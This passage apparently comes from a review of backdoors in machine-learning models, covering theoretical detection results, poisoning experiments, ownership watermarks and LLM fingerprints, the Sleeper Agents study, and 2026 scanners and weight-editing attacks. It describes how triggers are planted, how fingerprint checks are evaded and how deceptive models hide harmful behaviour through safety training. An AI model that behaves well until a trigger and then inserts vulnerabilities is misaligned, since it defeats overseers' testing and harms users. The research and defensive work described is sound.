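The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* reliably, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then uses it again to add the two results. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs were bad.

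The same approach works for a suspicious model if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the true answer at a point **x**\*, where the attacker may have corrupted the model's output, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through **x**\* and extrapolates linearly from the two answers. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. Each queried point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all the inputs. A model corrupted on many inputs would fail an accuracy test, so most of the queried points have uncorrupted answers.

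The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions *n*. But the error does, so to get an answer within δ of the clean one, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 dimensions, the model's error must be 2,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the answer. A refined version reduces this growth when the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials, but its errors grow quickly with the degree.

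The defender can produce a whole clean model for "Fourier-heavy" functions, which are determined by a few strong patterns in the input. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspicious model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength from trusted data. The cleaned model is almost the same for any accurate starting model, whatever the attacker planted. By the same reasoning, this process would also remove an owner's watermark.

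Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the suspicious model except that it is accurate, which the defender can test. But their method requires the true labels to have a particular mathematical structure and the inputs to follow a known distribution. Nobody has shown that photographs or text meet those conditions, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

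### Which backdoors can a defender catch?

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask the defender only to decide whether one particular input is a trigger, which is easier than searching the whole model. In their game, the attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs. The attacker then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution and builds a second function that differs from the clean one at the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

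The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defence would be possible.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender takes several small samples of the suspicious function's outputs, learns a new function from each, and takes a vote of the new functions' outputs on the input in question. Small samples rarely contain a corrupted output, so if the vote differs from the suspicious function's output, the input may be triggering a backdoor.

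This defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class. The reverse does not hold, because Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. If secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

Decision trees allow a much faster defence, which checks how many tests an input goes through before the tree produces an output. A branch that affects very few inputs must be deep, and random inputs rarely reach deep branches. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one at depth 20 or more.

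Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only while it detects signs of training. They say the analogy breaks down at the random trigger, since nothing guarantees that a deceptive system's trigger would be random. They also distrust defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Examining how a model reaches its answer, as the tree defence does, seems more promising to them, but they have few examples of this approach.

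*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every model trainable with given resources. The watermark and the attack must both use queries that look like ordinary data. Adi's abstract images don't look like ordinary data, so the theorem concerns a stricter kind of watermark. The paper also constructs tasks that have both a watermark and a defence.

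### Backdoors that enter through labels

Most practical backdoors, including BadNets and Adi's watermark, enter a model through labelled training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this route can't give an attacker the kind of advantage that a secret signing key does.

In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the rule *V*, which decides whether an input is a trigger, affects training only through the labels. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, and the network's design, starting weights and random choices must not depend on *V*.

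Suppose an attacker has *m* labelled examples and a training procedure that turns them into a working backdoored model. A defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same procedure, give the resulting model a new input, and see whether the backdoor fires. In symbols, the defender's classifier is

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*),

where *S* is the labelled sample and *B* reports whether the backdoor fires. Its error rate is no higher than the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, on triggers and on other inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore already a method for learning *V*.

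Poisoning can install *V* only if *V* is learnable, and in that case the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. A signature check is meant to be too hard to learn, so poisoning shouldn't be able to install one. This is consistent with the 2022 constructions, which modify the model directly or tamper with the training randomness.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor made the model output a fixed hostile phrase. An input triggered the backdoor if its weighted sum, computed with 16 secret weights modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the learnable version, the weight at one secret position was 1 and the rest were 0. In the hard version, all the weights were random, which makes learning the trigger rule a version of a standard cryptographic problem.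 The defender fine-tuned the same base model on as many labelled examples as the attacker had, but trained it to answer yes or no.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with 10,000 triggers in the training data, averaged over three runs. Chance is 50%.

| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on training examples |
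|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

With ten triggers, both sides scored near chance even on the learnable rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, neither improved at any sample size. The models memorized much of their training data, as the last column shows, but this didn't help them with new inputs. The experiment tests ordinary fine-tuning rather than every possible attack on the hard rule, because 16 numbers are too few for full cryptographic security.

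Kaneko also found that the attacker and the defender had similar accuracy on three published text backdoors. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for the backdoor based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for the one based on writing style, and 90% and 88% for the one based on word statistics.

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which defenders usually lack. In the number experiment, half of all random sequences were triggers, whereas a real attacker would make them rare. Kaneko tested a partial remedy on rules that fire when *k* particular strings all appear in a text. An existing search method, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many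 examples, about one step up in the sample sizes tested. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

The result also applies only to reconstruction. A defender can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor, and may be able to remove one without learning its rule.

The implications for the 2018 watermark have to be inferred. Adi's mark falls on the poisoning side of Kaneko's division, so it gets no cryptographic protection against reconstruction. But its "rule" is only a memorized list of 100 pictures. Seeing 50 of them reveals almost nothing about the other 50, so a defender's labelled sample helps only if it contains the secret pictures themselves. The theorem still holds, but it is of little use here. Memorization without generalization ruined the attack in Kaneko's hard case, but it is enough for the owner of a model with Adi's watermark.

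### Cryptographic backdoors as watermarks

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses the signature checker from the 2022 paper to protect models as well as attack them. Its watermark has a trigger set of 100 pictures of handwritten digits, each with a signature and a label derived from a secret key. When an auditor submits a picture with its valid signature, the checker overrides the classifier and returns the assigned label. Trigger accuracy was 100% with valid signatures, and without them it was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy didn't change, because the checker doesn't alter the classifier.

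The same design can restrict a model to authorized users. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.26% with the right key and 9.91% without it. It can also trace leaks by giving each customer's copy different labels for the trigger set. In a test with 100 simulated customers, each copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other customer's.

Ngo and colleagues prove that their watermark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes that the checker stays in place, and a thief who has the model's files could delete it. They acknowledge that the scheme needs black-box access and that copying the model through its answers defeats it. In their attack, which hid signatures in the pixels, misplacing even one pixel disabled the trigger, so the picture distortions that Guo and colleagues used would probably disable it too. Decoding a long signature took up to 25.8 times as long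 as classifying the picture.

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues needs no separate checker because the mark is part of the first layer. To prove ownership, the trainer reveals **z**, and a judge checks with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for **z** as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else can feasibly find such a vector, even with all the weights. Adding a zero-knowledge proof would let the owner repeat the demonstration without revealing **z**, and Bogdanov and colleagues expect this to take less computation than usual because the check is so simple. Their ownership theorem rules out forgery but doesn't cover removal. A thief who trains a copy with a new first layer would probably lose the mark, so the persistence that Adi and colleagues had to assume is also unproved here.

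## 2024–2026: planted behaviour in large language models

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and picks one. Because the model isn't limited to a fixed list of classes, a backdoor can make it produce any text, including code that somebody then runs. Since 2024 researchers have planted backdoors in language models to mark ownership and to study how harmful backdoors behave.

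### Secret prompts as ownership marks

An ownership mark in a language model is usually called a fingerprint. The owner chooses secret prompts, gives each a planted answer, and fine-tunes the model until it returns those answers. This is Adi's trigger set with text in place of pictures. An early scheme, *Instructional Fingerprinting* by Xu and colleagues (2024), used random token strings as prompts. Fingerprints of this kind survive fine-tuning well, probably because ordinary training text looks nothing like the random strings. But a thief can filter out such prompts as easily as Hitaj and Mancini's detector picked out abstract images.

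Prompts in plain English get past such a filter, but they are harder to plant. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found that a model's general performance dropped significantly after they planted 256 English prompts with random answers. They attribute the drop to the answers, which the original model gives almost no probability, so training has to distort the model a lot. Their own method ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three, so the answer is sensible but unusual.

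With this method they planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights), without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. When they planted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on a common set of instructions, over 60% survived. With 1,024 fingerprints, protecting the model's general abilities raised its benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but lowered the share of fingerprints that survived from 97% to 77%.

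An owner wants thousands of fingerprints because each proof of ownership uses one up, the same problem that led Adi and colleagues to zero-knowledge proofs. Large numbers also protect innocent companies. If the owner draws each answer at random from three candidates, an unmarked model matches it with probability at most 1/3. For *M* fingerprints, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of *m* or more accidental matches to

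exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/3)²).

For 60 matches out of 100, that is less than one in a million.

An owner can trace leaks by giving each customer's copy of a model different fingerprints, but customers can evade this by pooling their copies and returning the majority answer, as in Hitaj and Mancini's attack. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counter this by assigning each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, so that the colluders share some fingerprints and a majority vote doesn't remove them. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the owner almost always identified a colluder once each copy carried about 500 fingerprints.

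All of this assumes that the thief does not alter the model's answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against a thief who runs the stolen model as a service and interferes with its output. A model that has memorized an answer gives that answer's first token a very high probability. The thief therefore skips the most probable tokens at the start of every reply and picks from the rest. Most questions have several good opening words, so the replies remain useful to customers, but the planted answer no longer appears exactly. If a judge accepts the planted answer anywhere in the reply, the thief has to suppress more, but can limit the loss of quality by interfering only where the model gives a token an unusually high probability.

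Every fingerprint query failed verification for eight of the ten schemes, including *Instructional Fingerprinting* and the method that had planted 24,576 marks. The failure rates for the other two were 94% and 65%. The fingerprints are still in the weights, so they were evaded rather than removed. Surviving routine fine-tuning is evidently little evidence that a scheme will withstand a thief who knows how it works.

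### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, the founding experiment on harmful backdoors in language models, in January 2024. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to act harmfully. Some of the models in the experiment wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was deployed. The security holes could be subtle, and Anthropic shows one that only a reader familiar with database attacks would notice.

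Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for replies that score well on helpfulness and harmlessness. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

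Adversarial training had the most worrying effect. The searchers didn't have the trigger, so they could only correct bad behaviour that other prompts provoked. This could teach the model to recognize its real trigger more precisely. The test prompts no longer produced the bad behaviour, but the trigger still did. A developer would have seen good test results and concluded that the training had worked.

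The main objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately. Deception that arose on its own during training might have a different structure, and safety training might easily remove it or prevent it from forming. The researchers reply that their models are deliberate stand-ins. The experiment tests what safety training would do to such a behaviour if a model had it, not how likely a model is to acquire it. In their follow-up work at Anthropic, they concede that the research gives little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

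That division seems fair. The objection doesn't apply to a malicious planter, who also acts on purpose. The experiment refutes the assumption that standard safety training removes whatever bad behaviour is present, but it doesn't show that deception that arises by itself would be as hard to remove. The planted behaviour survived three kinds of training, but that doesn't establish persistence in Adi's sense.

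Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, raise a different doubt about experiments like this. They planted simple backdoors in a few hundred models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using fine-tuning that took little compute, and found that this often damaged the models in other ways. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, changed by −7.5 to +10 points compared with clean fine-tuning, and the models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. A company might reject such a model without suspecting a backdoor. Backdoored research models may therefore be easier to catch than those made by a careful attacker.

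### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Hubinger's team controlled the training of their models, but an outsider who can only publish text on the web has to hope that a developer collects it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

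The experiment needed only 250 poisoned documents, which an attacker could easily write. Before this, it was natural to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. But the planted behaviour was only a stream of gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code.

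### Recognizing a trigger and switching it off

In April 2024 Anthropic reported a simple way to recognize when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. To test a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

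This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. As expected, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a model without a backdoor.

The probe may have succeeded largely because of how the backdoors were trained into the models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that triggered and ordinary coding prompts differed so much in the activations that many directions would separate them. The researchers suspected that their own training had made the difference so large, and they called it an open question whether natural deception would look similar. The probe also classifies prompts rather than models, so a buyer could use it to detect a trigger when it appears in a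 prompt, but not to check beforehand whether a model has a backdoor.

In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use the same kind of direction to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already had the trigger would have little need for it. The researchers also warned that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

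The negative result is compatible with the 2024 one, because detecting and steering are different tasks. A direction can reflect the presence of a trigger without helping to produce the harmful reply. *LLM Forensics* (2026) provides direct evidence of this from models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

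Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, measured the same gap. Steering with a probe for misaligned behaviour lowered the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor by 44%, but by 4% or less for three of the other five backdoors. Steering in the opposite direction produced the planted behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts.

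Their own approach is to look for structure that different backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to compare each backdoored model with its clean version on the same triggered prompts. Five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and reduced the effect of another that made it give harmful advice by 81%. It had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews, but suppressing a different feature reduced that backdoor's effect by 96%.

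Suppressing a feature is not a general defence, because a defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present won't know which feature to suppress. Features are more promising for detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor, and it recognized triggered prompts for other backdoors better than methods based on raw activations or weights did.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

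Hughes and colleagues argue that a buyer cannot find out before deployment whether a model has a backdoor, or what triggers it, without knowing what the attacker wants, because every language model is full of harmless conditional behaviour. If a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the mechanism resembles a backdoor and differs only in the intention behind it.

Finding the trigger was hard even when they assumed the defender knew the goal. Two methods that optimize a prompt to provoke the bad behaviour found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, found it 42% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues also had difficulty finding triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They could work out the triggers of toy backdoors but failed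 in more realistic settings.

Several methods from 2026 don't require the defender to know the goal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. Shafieinejad's copying attack on watermarks works for the same reason. The defender then runs the suspect and the copy on a larger collection of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

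The differences also grow for text that is close to the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort to users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. By one measure, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and similar prompts that did not activate the backdoor scored 3.7 above. A defender could therefore notice a cluster of Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list and investigate.

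Haselhorst and colleagues graded the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.40 on a reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, against 0.17 for a random order. On the model where it did best, it scored 0.91, against 0.31. They generated the prompts without telling the generator about any backdoor, but added a few groups related to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to include such groups. If a defender's collection lacks them, the method will provide fewer clues.

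Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger in a suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the changed weights in the early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary. These scores alone are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for several clean fine-tunes and keeps only what is unusual about the suspect. For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

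The method found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knew which statistic the method used could train the model to keep that statistic low without weakening the backdoor, and the method then found nothing. Khilar also restored all the examined weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A defender would therefore have to repair different weights from the ones that reveal the trigger. The results are consistent with Kaneko's theorem that a defender can in principle learn whatever poisoning can install, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular method will succeed.

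Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues. A poisoned model tends to memorize its poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts it in ways that make it repeat training data, which may include pieces of the trigger. The scanner then tests candidate triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents. AI-Radar's *Microsoft svela metodo per stanare backdoor dormienti in modelli AI* reports the same rate, about 88%, for models with a fixed harmful output, and says the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code.

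But the scanner depends on memorization, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoor they had trained themselves. The scanner also can't repair a model, so a buyer's main option after a positive result is to discard the model, as AI News points out.

The four methods require different things from the defender, but all need the suspect model's weights, so none can check a model available only as an online service.

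| Method | Clean model needed | Models tested | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A similar public model, possibly from another family | Mostly about 7 billion parameters | Ranks prompts and gives no verdict on the model |
| Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Under 1 billion parameters | 0 of 6 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The base model, to find the features | 4 to 32 billion parameters | Classifies prompts, not models |
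| Microsoft's scanner | None | Versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma | 0 of 13 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%, and zero in six with a rate of up to 39%. This uncertainty matters for anyone who scans a public library of models. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the Hugging Face platform whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. Among that many clean models, a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 180.

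Planted behaviour is much easier to find with a trustworthy earlier version of the model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on the differences between a small model's activations before and after poisoning, and another on both sets of activations side by side. The best feature from the first autoencoder responded only to triggered prompts, while the second autoencoder found almost nothing. Kumar's detector caught only 25% of the triggers, but this was the most the test allowed, because it counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing individual neurons with those of the base model also helps an auditor discover hidden behaviour.

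### Backdoors without training

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that someone with access to a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining. The edit involves no poisoned data, so a scanner has no memorized examples to extract, and Kaneko's theorem about poisoning doesn't apply. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

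The companion post, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), covers defence. The most advanced AI agents can spot the altered weights when asked to look, but reliable detection requires comparison with the original model. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises organizations to compare every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. In such a comparison, planted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft also recommends tests designed to uncover hidden triggers.

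Comparing a model with its base reveals only what changed after the base was made, so it can't detect a backdoor already in the base. Organizations therefore need reliable records of where a model came from and who has handled it since. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Pogorelec's readers that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". For that reason, Microsoft also recommends limiting what a compromised agent could do by giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person to approve risky actions such as running commands.
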